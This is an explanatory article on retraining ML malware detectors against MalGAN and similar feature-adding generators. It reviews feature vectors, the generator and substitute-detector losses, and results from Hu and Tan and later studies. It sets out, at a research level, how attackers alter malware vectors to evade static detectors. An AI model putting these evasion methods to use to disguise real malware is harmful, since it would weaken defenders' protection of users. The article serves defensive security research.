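# Retraining Malware Detectors Against MalGAN and Other Generators That Learn to Add Features

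## Detectors that read programs as lists of features, and how an attacker answers them

A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or benign (harmless). Many detectors now use a classifier, a statistical model trained on labelled examples of both. An attacker can alter a malicious program until the classifier labels it benign, and the altered program is called an adversarial example. Defenders usually respond by collecting adversarial examples, labelling them as malware, and retraining the detector, but the attacker can then adapt to the retrained detector.

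Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, automated the attacker's half of the cycle of attack and retraining. Their system, MalGAN, uses a neural network that learns which harmless-looking features to add to malware. Other researchers have since run the cycle with different detectors and attackers. In some experiments the attacker evades the detector again after every retraining, while in others evasion almost disappears. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the detectors represent programs and what each experiment measured.

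### From a program to a row of zeros and ones

These detectors use static analysis, which inspects a program's file without running it. A Windows program's file contains an import table, which lists the functions the program uses from the operating system and other libraries. The set of functions that each of these provides is called an application programming interface, or API. For instance, the function WriteFile writes data to a file.

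To prepare programs for a classifier, the defender first chooses a fixed list of features, such as 160 API functions. Each program then becomes a row of 160 digits, called a binary feature vector, with a 1 for each function the program uses and a 0 for each one it doesn't. The vector leaves out the order, number and purpose of the calls.

Hu and Tan used 160 API functions. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave each of the 22,761 distinct API calls in their collection of Windows files a position in the feature vector. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used 545,333 features for Android apps in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, including permissions, network addresses and API calls. The average app had 48 of these features, so the vectors are almost entirely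 zeros. This representation is crude but takes little compute, and Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) still describe it as state of the art for static malware detection in *More Is Never Less*.

The simplest classifier for such vectors is a linear model. It assigns each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and flags the program if the total passes a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until the totals separate the labelled malware from the labelled benign programs. Features typical of malware tend to get positive weights, and features typical of benign software tend to get negative ones. A neural network's first layer computes many such sums, and later layers combine them. Grosse and colleagues' network, which had two hidden layers of 200 units each, reached about 98% accuracy on Android apps, missing about 7% of the malware and wrongly flagging 3.3% of the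 benign apps.

Adding up evidence also makes these models easy to fool. Suppose a linear model has a threshold of 3 and a malicious program has three suspicious features, each of weight +2. The total is 6, so the model flags the program. If the attacker adds four features of weight −1, the total falls to 2 and the program passes, even though it still has every suspicious feature. Herzog and colleagues trace two versions of this effect in neural networks. Added features can cancel the signal in units that respond to malware, or they can accumulate in units that respond to benign software until those units outweigh the rest. They propose a monotone detector, in which adding a feature never lowers the malware score.

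### Why attackers usually only add

Changing a 1 to a 0 means removing something from the program that the malware may need. Hu and Tan give the example of WriteFile, without which the malware can't write files normally and may break. Changing a 0 to a 1 is safer, because a program can usually carry an extra import without behaving differently. Most of the research therefore studies the addition-only attack, in which the attacker can only change 0s to 1s.

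Because the attacker can only add features, each malware sample has a reachable set, which contains all the feature vectors the attacker can produce from it. Al-Dujaili and colleagues illustrate this with three features. From the vector [1,0,0], an attacker can reach [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1], or leave the vector as it is, which makes four possibilities. In general, a sample with *k* of *m* features present has 2^(*m*−*k*) reachable vectors. With 160 features and 20 of them present, that is 2^140, or about 10^42. No defender can put them all into a training set, so every form of retraining uses only a tiny sample of them.

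Restricting attackers to adding features is a modelling choice. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could also remove or disguise features, but leave this outside their study. The attacker's capability set is the full list of changes that an experiment permits. A detector that withstands one capability set may fail against a larger one.

### Changing a vector and changing a program

Building a working program that matches an altered vector can be much harder than altering the vector. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) analysed this gap in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They call the set of vectors the feature space and the set of actual programs the problem space. A detector can always compute a vector from a program, but a vector generally can't be converted back into a program, because several programs can share one vector and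 some vectors match no working program. Even inserting a single API call can change more than the intended feature, since the call needs valid parameters and may bring in other code that it depends on. These additions switch on further features, called side-effect features, which can raise or lower the malware score.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes to the file itself, the malicious behaviour must survive, the result must look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must withstand automatic clean-up such as the removal of dead code. Grosse and colleagues only made additions to the Android manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and permissions. Each addition takes one line and doesn't change the app's behaviour. Pierazzi and colleagues object that a defender could strip out such additions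 by looking for permissions that the app never uses. Their own attack transplants working slices of code from benign apps into malware, and it took only minutes per app on average.

The most useful result in their paper for interpreting the experiments is a theorem that an attack on real programs can succeed only if an attack on the vectors, under the matching constraints, also succeeds. The reverse does not hold, so success against vectors, which is what Hu and Tan measured, may overstate what an attacker could achieve with working malware. But a detector that withstands every permitted change to its vectors also withstands the real programs that those changes describe.

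### What the attacker can see, and how a generator learns

Attackers also differ in what they know. Grosse and colleagues assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model and all its parameters. Their method uses the gradient to estimate how much each absent feature would move the network's output towards "benign", adds the most effective one, and repeats up to 20 times. Depending on the network, 35% to 84% of the malware it had previously caught then evaded detection.

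A black-box detector shows the attacker only its output. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note that some attackers see a probability and others only a label, and that the number of queries may be limited. Hu and Tan assumed that the attacker knows which features the detector uses but not its learning algorithm or parameters. They argue that attackers can discover the features by experiment, for example by swapping API names in the import tables of benign and malicious programs and checking whether the verdicts change.

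Hu and Tan based MalGAN on the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained in alternation. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Each discriminator update makes it better at separating real samples from artificial ones, and each generator update follows the discriminator's gradient to make the artificial samples harder to separate. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to counterfeiters and police. They prove that under ideal conditions training ends with artificial samples distributed exactly like the real ones, so the discriminator assigns every sample a probability of one half. In MalGAN, the generator starts from a malware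 vector and chooses features to add. Its gradient comes from a substitute detector, a network that the attacker trains to copy the black-box detector's verdicts.

### Retraining on a batch, and training under constant attack

To retrain a finished detector, the defender attacks it, adds the resulting adversarial examples to the training data under their true label, and trains again. Grosse and colleagues tried this with batches of 20, 100 and 250 adversarial examples, then ran their attack again on each retrained network. The gains were small. For one network, adding 100 examples lowered the attack's success rate from 73% to 67%, but adding 250 raised it to as much as 79%.

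Adversarial training generates new attacks throughout the training process, always against the model as it currently stands. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as a min-max problem for images, and Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted it to malware:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\bar{x}\in S(x)} L(\theta,\bar{x},y)\Big]$$

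θ stands for the detector's parameters, *x* for a feature vector, *y* for its true label and *S*(*x*) for the reachable set. The loss *L* increases as the detector's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the reachable vector with the highest loss. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the average (𝔼) of these worst losses low. In practice, Al-Dujaili and colleagues apply the inner step only to malware, since people who write benign software have no reason to evade detection.

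If a defender could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the loss close to zero, no permitted change, known or unknown, would fool the detector. The reachable sets are far too large to search completely, so the defender has to settle for a search that finds bad cases quickly. Al-Dujaili and colleagues compared several such searches and found that the choice mattered a great deal. A network trained against a search that adds one feature at a time missed 7.9% of the malware altered by that search, but 99.5% of the malware altered by a different one. Their most robust network, trained with a randomised search, kept evasion at or below 7% for all four searches they had designed, but it still missed 35% of the malware altered with the method of Grosse and colleagues.

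Most of the later experiments repeat a cycle of attacking the current detector and then retraining it. This method falls between a single retraining and full adversarial training: the attack adapts to the detector repeatedly, but only after each complete retraining, not at every training step.

### Three measurements

Suppose an attacker trains a generator against a new detector and cuts the detection rate, the share of malware samples the detector flags, to 5%. The defender retrains the detector on the generator's outputs, and it then flags 100% of fresh outputs from the same generator. The attacker trains the generator again, this time against the retrained detector, and the rate drops back to 5%. These figures are invented, but an experiment can report or omit each of the three measurements.

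| Detector | Attacker | Detection rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Generator trained against the original detector | 5% |
| Retrained | The same generator, unchanged | 100% |
| Retrained | Generator trained again, against the retrained detector | 5% |

An experiment that stops once the retrained detector catches 100% of the generator's samples can make the detector look much harder to evade than it is. If the generator adds the same dozen functions to nearly every sample, retraining can teach the detector to treat that combination as a mark of malware. When the attacker trains the generator again, it can switch to a different dozen that the detector hasn't learned to associate with malware.

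The 100% comes from an unchanged-attacker test, which measures a retrained detector on outputs of the attacker whose examples it trained on. The final 5% comes from a retrained-attacker test, in which the attacker first retrains, either from its previous state or from scratch. Carlini and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient to defend against attacks that do not adapt, and call an evaluation limited to them "of very limited utility". The unchanged-attacker test can still reveal that retraining failed outright, and it shows how the detector handles criminals who keep using an old tool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of broken defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. Under this definition, the attack must take into account any change to the defence, so every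 retraining calls for a new attack.

Experiments show how much the results of a retrained-attacker test can vary. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors for three malware families with a tool that learns by trial and error which changes to a Windows file help it evade detection. The tool can add to the file and also make other changes, such as renaming parts of it. After each stage of training, the researchers ran the tool against the current detector.

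| Malware family | Evasion before retraining | After one retraining | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of retraining nearly eliminated evasion for Mokes but barely reduced it for DCRat. Three to five rounds nearly eliminated it in every family. The samples were small, with 250 malicious files per family for training and testing combined. The 1.89% for Strab corresponds to one file in 53.

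A low detection rate against a retrained attacker shows that the detector is vulnerable, because one working attack is enough to prove it. A high rate is weaker evidence, and its value depends on how hard the attacker tried, since the attacker may have trained too briefly, made too few queries or searched in the wrong places. A high rate also needs to be reported with the false alarm rate, because a detector that flags every program would score 100% on all three measurements. The most robust network of Al-Dujaili and colleagues wrongly flagged 11.8% of benign files, compared with 8.2% for the network with ordinary training.

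## How MalGAN learns which features to add

The gradient attack of Grosse and colleagues runs a new search for every program it alters. In 2017 Hu and Tan proposed training a neural network on many malware samples so that it could alter any malware vector in a single pass. This network, the generator, learns from the substitute detector's gradients because the attacker cannot get gradients from the black-box detector.

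### From malware vector to altered vector

The generator takes in the malware's feature vector, *m*, and a list, *z*, of random numbers between 0 and 1. The random numbers let a trained generator produce many altered versions of the same program, instead of returning the same additions every time. In the experiment, *m* had 160 digits and *z* had 10 numbers. These 170 values passed through a hidden layer of 256 units to an output layer of 160 units, one for each API function.

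The output layer applies a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The resulting list, *o*, holds one value per feature. MalGAN turns each value above 0.5 into a 1 and every other value into a 0, which gives a binary vector *o*′. It then combines *o*′ with the original vector using OR, an operation that returns 1 wherever at least one of the two vectors has a 1:

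$$m' = m \lor o'$$

The OR enforces the addition-only rule, because every 1 in the malware vector stays a 1 in the altered vector *m*′ whatever the generator outputs.

The 0.5 threshold causes a problem in training. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. If a tiny change moves an output from 0.70 to 0.71, the digit after the threshold is 1 in both cases, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. For training, Hu and Tan therefore replace the threshold and the OR with a smooth stand-in that takes the larger of the two values at each position:

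$$G(m,z) = \max(m,\,o)$$

For a feature the malware already has, the larger of the malware's value and the generator's output is always 1. The generator's output therefore affects the result only for features the malware lacks, where the output is the larger value and a small change in it changes the result.

To illustrate both calculations, suppose there are five possible features, the malware has the first and fourth, and the generator outputs 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6.

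| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware vector *m* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generator output *o* | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| After the 0.5 threshold, *o*′ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered vector *m*′ = *m* OR *o*′ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smooth stand-in max(*m*, *o*) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Can a gradient reach the generator? | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The attack adds features 2 and 5. Feature 4 stays because the malware already has it, even though the generator's output for it is only 0.1. Feature 3 is absent from the altered vector, but the generator's output for it still receives a gradient, so the generator can learn to raise that output above 0.5 and add the feature later.

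### Training against a copy of the detector

The substitute detector is a neural network with 160 inputs, a hidden layer of 256 units and a single output, *D*(*x*), which estimates the probability that vector *x* is malware. It trains on altered malware from the generator and on benign programs that the attacker has collected. The black-box detector labels all of these programs, and the substitute learns those labels instead of the true ones. The substitute is useful to the attacker because it copies the black box's mistakes, such as labeling altered malware as benign, along with its correct answers.

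Hu and Tan train the substitute by minimising this loss:

$$L_D = -\mathbb{E}_{x\in BB_{\text{benign}}}\log\big(1-D(x)\big)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in BB_{\text{malware}}}\log D(x)$$

*BB*<sub>benign</sub> is the set of vectors that the black box labelled benign, *BB*<sub>malware</sub> is the set it labelled malware, and 𝔼 is an average. The loss grows when the substitute disagrees with the black box, especially when the substitute is confident. For example, a vector that the black box flagged as malware contributes about 0.11 if the substitute gives it a 0.9 probability of being malware, and about 2.30 if the substitute gives it 0.1.

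The generator has its own loss, averaged over the attacker's malware and the random numbers:

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_{m,z}\,\log D\big(G(m,z)\big)$$

Minimising it lowers the probability of malware that the substitute assigns to the altered samples. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of malware and let the generator alter it.
2. Draw a batch of benign programs.
3. Submit both batches to the black-box detector and record its verdicts.
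4. Adjust the substitute's weights to reduce *L*<sub>*D*</sub>.
5. Adjust the generator's weights to reduce *L*<sub>*G*</sub>.

To illustrate the last step with the five-feature example, suppose the substitute is a linear model with weights 2, −1, −3, 2 and 0.5, followed by a sigmoid. (These weights are invented, and the real substitute had a hidden layer.) For the smooth vector, the total is 2 − 0.7 − 0.6 + 2 + 0.3 = 3.0, which the sigmoid turns into a malware probability of about 0.953. For this model, the gradient of the loss at each absent feature is (1 − *D*) times the feature's weight, which is −0.047 for feature 2, −0.142 for feature 3 and +0.024 for feature 5.

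Training reduces the loss by pushing the outputs for features 2 and 3 up and the output for feature 5 down. If the output for feature 3 rises above the threshold and the output for feature 5 falls below it, the altered vector becomes (1,1,1,1,0). Its total is 0, so the substitute gives it a malware probability of 0.5, compared with 0.971 for the altered vector in the table. The gradients also contain the factor 1 − *D*, which is small when the substitute gives a sample a malware probability near 1, so the generator's training signal is weakest for the samples that are furthest from evading detection.

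The smooth stand-in can also skew the generator's training, because an output of 0.4 counts towards the substitute's total but becomes 0 at the threshold. If 100 absent features each had a weight of −1 and an output of 0.4, the total would fall by 40 even though the attack added no features. The way Hu and Tan chose the final generator offers some protection against this. They trained for at most 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and kept the generator from the epoch with the lowest detection rate on a separate validation set.

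MalGAN's substitute and generator work together against the black-box detector, whereas the two networks of an ordinary GAN compete with each other. The detector stays fixed throughout training, and the defender cannot respond until the attack is finished.

*L*<sub>*G*</sub> does not depend on how many features the generator adds. If three additions reduce the substitute's malware probability to 0.02 and ninety reduce it to 0.01, the loss is lower with ninety. Training therefore does not discourage the generator from adding features that help only slightly.

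### The first attack

Hu and Tan collected 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, of which about 30% were malware, and represented each by 160 system-level API functions. They attacked six types of detector:

- Logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability.
- A support vector machine, which places the boundary between malware and benign programs as far as possible from the nearest examples of each.
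- A decision tree, which asks a sequence of yes/no questions about the features.
- A random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees.
- A multi-layer perceptron, which is a plain neural network.
- A vote among the other five.

Hu and Tan ran the attack under two assumptions about the attacker's data. In the shared-data version, the attacker and the defender trained on the same 80% of the programs, and the other 20% was for testing. In the separate-data version, each side trained on its own 40%, again with 20% for testing. Hu and Tan expected a real attacker's data to overlap partly with the defender's, since attackers and antivirus companies both collect programs from public sources. The table gives the share of test malware that each detector flagged.

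| Detector | Shared data: before attack | Shared data: after attack | Separate data: before attack | Separate data: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
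| Vote | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

The test set contained roughly 10,800 malware samples, so 0.19% is about 20 of them. The generator had not trained on any of these samples, so it had learned alterations that work on new malware. Separate training data barely helped the defender. Even the decision tree, which did best, missed almost 98% of the altered malware.

Hu and Tan attribute the small differences to how well the substitute could imitate each detector. Logistic regression and support vector machines are similar in structure to a neural network, and the multi-layer perceptron is one. Trees divide the vectors differently, so a neural network copies them less exactly. The vote offered no protection because most of the detectors in it were easy to copy.

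These figures come from a first attack on detectors that had never trained on MalGAN's output. When Hu and Tan retrained the random forest, it caught the altered malware, but only until they trained MalGAN again. They don't report what share of benign programs each of the six detectors wrongly flagged to reach its original detection rate.

The attack also required many verdicts from the black box. The random forest's detection rate fell unsteadily and approached zero around the 40th epoch. With shared data, the attacker trained on about 108,000 programs, including some 32,000 malware samples. If every epoch used each malware sample once, the black box had to classify about 1.3 million altered vectors by the 40th epoch. Hu and Tan did not limit queries, but a commercial service might notice or block that many.

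### Why a simpler gradient attack did worse

Hu and Tan also tested whether an attacker needs a generator. They adapted the method of Grosse and colleagues, which adds one feature at a time, to attack the random forest. Since a random forest has no gradient, they trained a substitute neural network to imitate it and used the substitute's gradients to choose each feature. In one version they kept the substitute fixed after its initial training, and in another they retrained it after every addition, using the altered malware from the whole training set.

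| Attack on the random forest | Training malware detected | Test malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.62% | 95.38% |
| Gradient attack, fixed substitute | 93.52% | 90.96% |
| Gradient attack, retrained substitute | 46.18% | 90.12% |
| MalGAN | 0.20% | 0.19% |

(The rows for no attack and for MalGAN come from the shared-data experiment.)

The gradient attack achieved very little with a fixed substitute. Hu and Tan explain that the substitute had learned from ordinary programs, while each addition made the malware vectors less like ordinary programs. After several additions, the substitute's estimates no longer matched the random forest's classifications, and its gradients pointed to the wrong features. Retraining the substitute on altered samples corrected this for about half of the training malware but hardly at all for the test malware. Hu and Tan say the substitute failed to generalise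 because the altered samples had an odd distribution. They attribute MalGAN's success to its generator, which they think can learn more complex transformations than a search that adds one feature at a time can find.

Another plausible reason for the gap on test malware is that the gradient attack computes its changes separately for each sample, so it can exploit errors in the substitute that are specific to that sample. A generator uses the same weights for every sample. If those weights alter new malware much as they altered the training malware, the altered samples will resemble many that the black box has already labeled. Hu and Tan didn't test this explanation, and the attacks they compared also differ in other ways. The gradient attack stops as soon as a sample passes as benign, while MalGAN has no limit on how many features it can add. Hu and Tan don't report how many features either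 attack added.

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, counted the changes when they ran both attacks on Android apps. They used Drebin, a standard collection of Android apps, which they reduced to 500 features, and APDS, which had 330 features, all permissions. Their gradient attack had direct access to a neural network detector and could change at most 25 features.

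| Dataset | Attack | Average features changed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 500 features | Gradient attack | 1.89 | 33% |
| Drebin, 500 features | MalGAN | 227.46 | 0% |
| APDS, 330 features | Gradient attack | 13.57 | 100% |
| APDS, 330 features | MalGAN | 163.90 | 77% |

Here the gradient attack did better than MalGAN on both datasets, with far fewer changes. This suggests that it failed in Hu and Tan's experiment more because the substitute detector was poor than because the attack searches one feature at a time. On Drebin, MalGAN's additions made malware slightly easier to detect. The detector missed 5% of the unaltered samples but only 3% of the altered ones. Podschwadt and Takabi suggest that larger networks might have made MalGAN more effective.

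Podschwadt and Takabi's study is not a close replication, however. They appear to have trained MalGAN against one neural network and measured its success on a larger one, which is harder than attacking the network it trained against. APDS is also tiny, with only 398 apps, about 100 of them in the test set. The number of changes is the more informative result, since one would expect it from a loss with no penalty on additions. They note that the original design has "no way of controlling the modification count" and suggest adding such a penalty to the generator's loss.

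### What the attacker had to know

MalGAN's generator has one output for each of the detector's features, so the attacker needs the complete list before training can begin. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) call this a notable limitation in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*. They built an attack in which the attacker knows nothing about the features and receives only a benign or malicious verdict for each file. They attribute its much lower evasion rates to the attacker's lack of information.

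In *Training GANs to Generate Adversarial Examples Against Malware Classification*, Labaca Castro, Schmitt and Dreo Rodosek also consider it unrealistic to assume that the attacker can identify every feature. They add that API functions are commonly used to represent Windows programs, but that changing them alone may not be enough to evade a real detector. Their own design used a detector with 2,350 features, including information from file headers, sections and text strings. MalGAN's near-zero detection rates therefore apply when the detector uses only 160 API functions as features and the attacker knows which ones.

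Kawai and colleagues tried to relax some of these assumptions in 2019 with Improved MalGAN. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes the main changes. The attacker and the detector drew their lists of API functions from different datasets, so the attacker no longer had an exact copy of the detector's list. The detector ran as a separate program and returned only its results to MalGAN. Kawai and colleagues also used every API function in their data instead of a selection, and replaced both of MalGAN's networks with designs adapted from an image-generating GAN.

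Separate lists make the attack more realistic because some of the attacker's choices are wasted. Adding a function that the detector doesn't check leaves the verdict unchanged, and the generator can never add a function that is missing from the attacker's list, even if the detector checks it. The attack's success therefore depends on how much the two lists overlap. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), another survey, cites the separate lists as an example of how Kawai and colleagues made MalGAN more realistic.

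Improved MalGAN also trained on a single malware sample. This suits an attacker who wants to hide one particular program, but it loses a notable strength of Hu and Tan's original generator, which altered thousands of test samples it had never seen. Success with a generator trained on one sample is evidence about that sample only. According to the 2021 survey of malware analysis, using more features improved both the detectors and the attack, so longer feature lists didn't clearly favour either side.

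### Vectors without programs

Hu and Tan didn't build programs from their altered vectors, so they couldn't check that the malware would run or still do harm. Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the step from vectors to legitimate files is essential and that nobody had studied it in the general case. Labaca Castro and colleagues raise a similar objection. *Learning to Look Benign* (Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues, 2026) compares MalGAN with six other attacks and still describes it as having "no demonstrated mapping" to changes in real Windows files.

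Some researchers consider the gap between MalGAN's outputs and actual files small because MalGAN only adds features. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), a study of detectors for malicious PDF files, acknowledges that the outputs are not actual files. It still treats MalGAN as a feasible attack, reasoning that an attacker could add the corresponding objects to a real PDF. This argument is strongest for detectors that only check whether an object is present, and for alterations that add only a few objects.

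It is weaker for a generator that adds features without limit, because each addition can bring the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues describe. In Podschwadt and Takabi's APDS experiment, MalGAN changed an average of 164 of the 330 permission features, and an app that requests half of those permissions would be hard to disguise as an ordinary one.

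## MalGAN's ten rounds of retraining

Hu and Tan cite earlier research that had found retraining very effective against adversarial examples, even under repeated attack. After MalGAN's first attack, they tested whether retraining the detector would also stop a generator.

They ran this test only on the random forest, which they chose for its good performance. They first retrained the forest on MalGAN's adversarial examples, then retrained MalGAN against the updated forest.

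| Detector | Generator | Training malware detected | Test malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forest | First generator | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| Retrained forest | First generator, unchanged | 100% | 100% |
| Retrained forest | Retrained generator | 0% | 0% |

(The first row comes from the shared-data experiment. Hu and Tan don't say how they divided the data for the other two.)

MalGAN needed at most one epoch of retraining to bring the detection rate from 100% to 0%, compared with about 40 epochs for its first training. Hu and Tan then alternated between retraining the forest and retraining MalGAN ten times, and got the same result every time. They round the rates to whole numbers, so at 0% the forest could still have detected a few dozen of the roughly 10,800 malware samples in the test set. Even so, in all ten rounds it scored 100% on the unchanged-attacker test and detected almost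 nothing on the retrained-attacker test.

### What the forest learned

If Hu and Tan kept the test samples out of the retraining data, as is usual, the forest must have learned something that the generator's outputs have in common, because it reached 100% on the test malware. Memorising each altered vector could explain only the 100% on the training malware.

The original forest's results also suggest that the added features made the malware easier to recognise. Before any attack, that forest missed 4.62% of the unaltered test malware, or about 500 programs. The retrained forest caught the altered version of every test sample, including those 500.

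This would make sense if the generator adds mostly the same functions to all of its malware. When two of those functions rarely occur together in benign programs, a decision tree can identify the altered samples by checking for only those two.

A rule like that fails once a retrained generator adds different functions. Hu and Tan similarly explain that the generator's weights determine how often each combination of features appears in the adversarial examples, so an attacker who keeps changing the weights leaves the detector without "stable patterns" to learn. The recovery within one epoch also suggests that retraining left most of the forest's original weaknesses in place. But Hu and Tan didn't report which functions the generator added in each round, so they can't confirm this explanation directly.

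### A cycle with four features

An invented example shows how a detector can keep passing one test and failing the other. All malware has feature *a*, and the attacker can add *b*, *c* or *d*. The training data contain 100 malware samples with *a* alone and 90 benign programs, of which 40 have *a* and *b*, 30 have *a* and *c*, and 20 have *a* and *d*.

The detector can flag every program that has *a*, or every such program except those that also have one particular feature. Training chooses the rule with the fewest errors, counting each missed malware sample and each wrongly flagged benign program as one error. After each attack, the defender discards any adversarial examples from earlier rounds and adds 100 new ones to the original data.

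| Rule for programs with *a* | Errors on original data | Errors with 100 examples of *a* + *b* added | Errors with 100 examples of *a* + *c* added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse programs with *b* | **50** | 150 | **50** |
| Excuse programs with *c* | 60 | **60** | 160 |
| Excuse programs with *d* | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Excuse none | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The original detector labels programs with *b* as benign, because that rule makes only 50 errors. The generator learns to add *b*, and all the malware evades detection. When the defender retrains on these examples, that rule becomes the worst option, and the best is to label programs with *c* as benign instead. The new detector flags every program with *a* and *b*, so it detects 100% of the malware from the unchanged generator.

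The generator then learns to add *c*, and the detection rate falls to 0%. The defender replaces the old adversarial examples with the new ones and retrains again. The malware data no longer contains examples with both *a* and *b*, so the best rule again treats programs with *b* as benign. The detector is now identical to the original, so the generator can evade it by adding *b* again.

This cycle can continue for ten rounds or many more, with the same two detection rates each time, but only if the defender discards the earlier examples. If the defender kept both batches, the retrained detector would stop treating either *b* or *c* as a sign that a program is benign.

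The example reproduces the pattern in Hu and Tan's results, but their forest may have failed for another reason. With 160 functions to choose from, the generator might have found a new combination in each of the ten rounds, even if the defender had kept every old example. The two detection rates would look the same in both cases.

### What the ten rounds leave open

Hu and Tan don't say whether the forest's training data in later rounds included the adversarial examples from earlier ones. This is the most important gap in their report. If they discarded the old examples, the experiment shows that a defender who responds only to the latest attack can lose repeatedly, but it is little evidence about one who accumulates examples. Testing the tenth forest on the first generator's outputs would have helped settle the question, because a low detection rate would have meant that the forest could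 no longer detect examples that an earlier version had been retrained to catch.

The number of added features could also change the conclusion. If MalGAN added 100 of the 160 functions to every program, a defender might stop it by rejecting programs with implausibly many imports. A retrained generator could try to evade that rule by adding fewer functions, but Hu and Tan's results don't show whether a few would be enough to avoid detection.

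A later experiment suggests that the concern is realistic. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Machine Learning for Malware Obfuscation*, Kudirka (2026) ran MalGAN on EMBER, a public dataset of features from Windows programs. The vectors covered 3,046 imported functions, and Kudirka kept only programs that imported at most 14 of them. Kudirka tried 15 versions of MalGAN against each of three types of detector.

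| Detector | Average features changed, lowest to highest across 15 versions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted decision trees | 1,824 to 2,328 | 100% in all versions |
| Decision tree | 536 to 2,279 | 100% in all versions |
| Logistic regression | 323 to 1,543 | 100% in all versions |

Even the version with the fewest changes raised the number of these imports per program from at most 14 to an average of more than 300. A simple limit on the number of imports would have caught the altered programs. Kudirka suggests that the large number of additions may explain the perfect success rate. The thesis confirms that a first MalGAN attack can work on other data, but Kudirka didn't retrain the detectors.

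Hu and Tan also don't report how many benign programs the retrained forest wrongly flagged, or how much unaltered malware it still caught. The retrained generator evaded the forest whatever these figures were, but they would show whether the forest became less accurate on other programs when it reached 100% detection, and whether the defender could have used a stricter detector. If the forest already flagged many benign programs, the defender would have had little room to make it stricter.

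The gradient-boosted trees in Kudirka's thesis were meant to keep false alarms at or below 0.5%. But the published error counts match the sizes of the malware and benign groups only if the evaluation swapped their labels. In that case, the detector wrongly flagged 1,776 of 2,865 benign programs, or 62%, which would make its 99.73% detection rate on unaltered malware much less impressive.

Hu and Tan also don't report the number of queries, though this matters more for how quickly an attacker could adapt than for whether the forest can be evaded. Finally, they retrained only the forest. It had been slightly harder to evade than most of the other detectors in the first attack, so there is some reason to expect the others to fail as well, but different detectors can respond differently to the same added examples.

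### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Apparently no one has published a replication of all ten rounds. Ecosyste.ms' *Malware-GAN* entry describes a public reimplementation from 2018, which used 3,000 malware samples, 1,500 benign programs and 128 API functions. The reimplementation includes a test of a retrained random forest, but the entry doesn't mention repeated rounds.

In the closest published comparison, *Mal-D2GAN*, Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025) built a new generator and ran MalGAN alongside it. They ran 20,000 programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing software, and recorded 160 API features. They retrained five types of detector and then retrained MalGAN against them.

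Three of these types did not appear in Hu and Tan's experiments. AdaBoost and gradient boosting build a sequence of simple models, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A *k*-nearest-neighbours detector gives a program the most common label among the training programs most similar to it. The table shows the share of MalGAN's adversarial examples that each detector caught.

| Detector | First attack (test set) | Retrained detector, unchanged MalGAN | Retrained detector, retrained MalGAN |
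|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 31.80% | 100% | 16.96% |
| Decision tree | 6.33% | 100% | 36.90% |
| AdaBoost | 15.93% | 100% | 20.72% |
| Gradient boosting | 51.33% | 100% | 43.61% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 61.31% | 100% | 87.29% |

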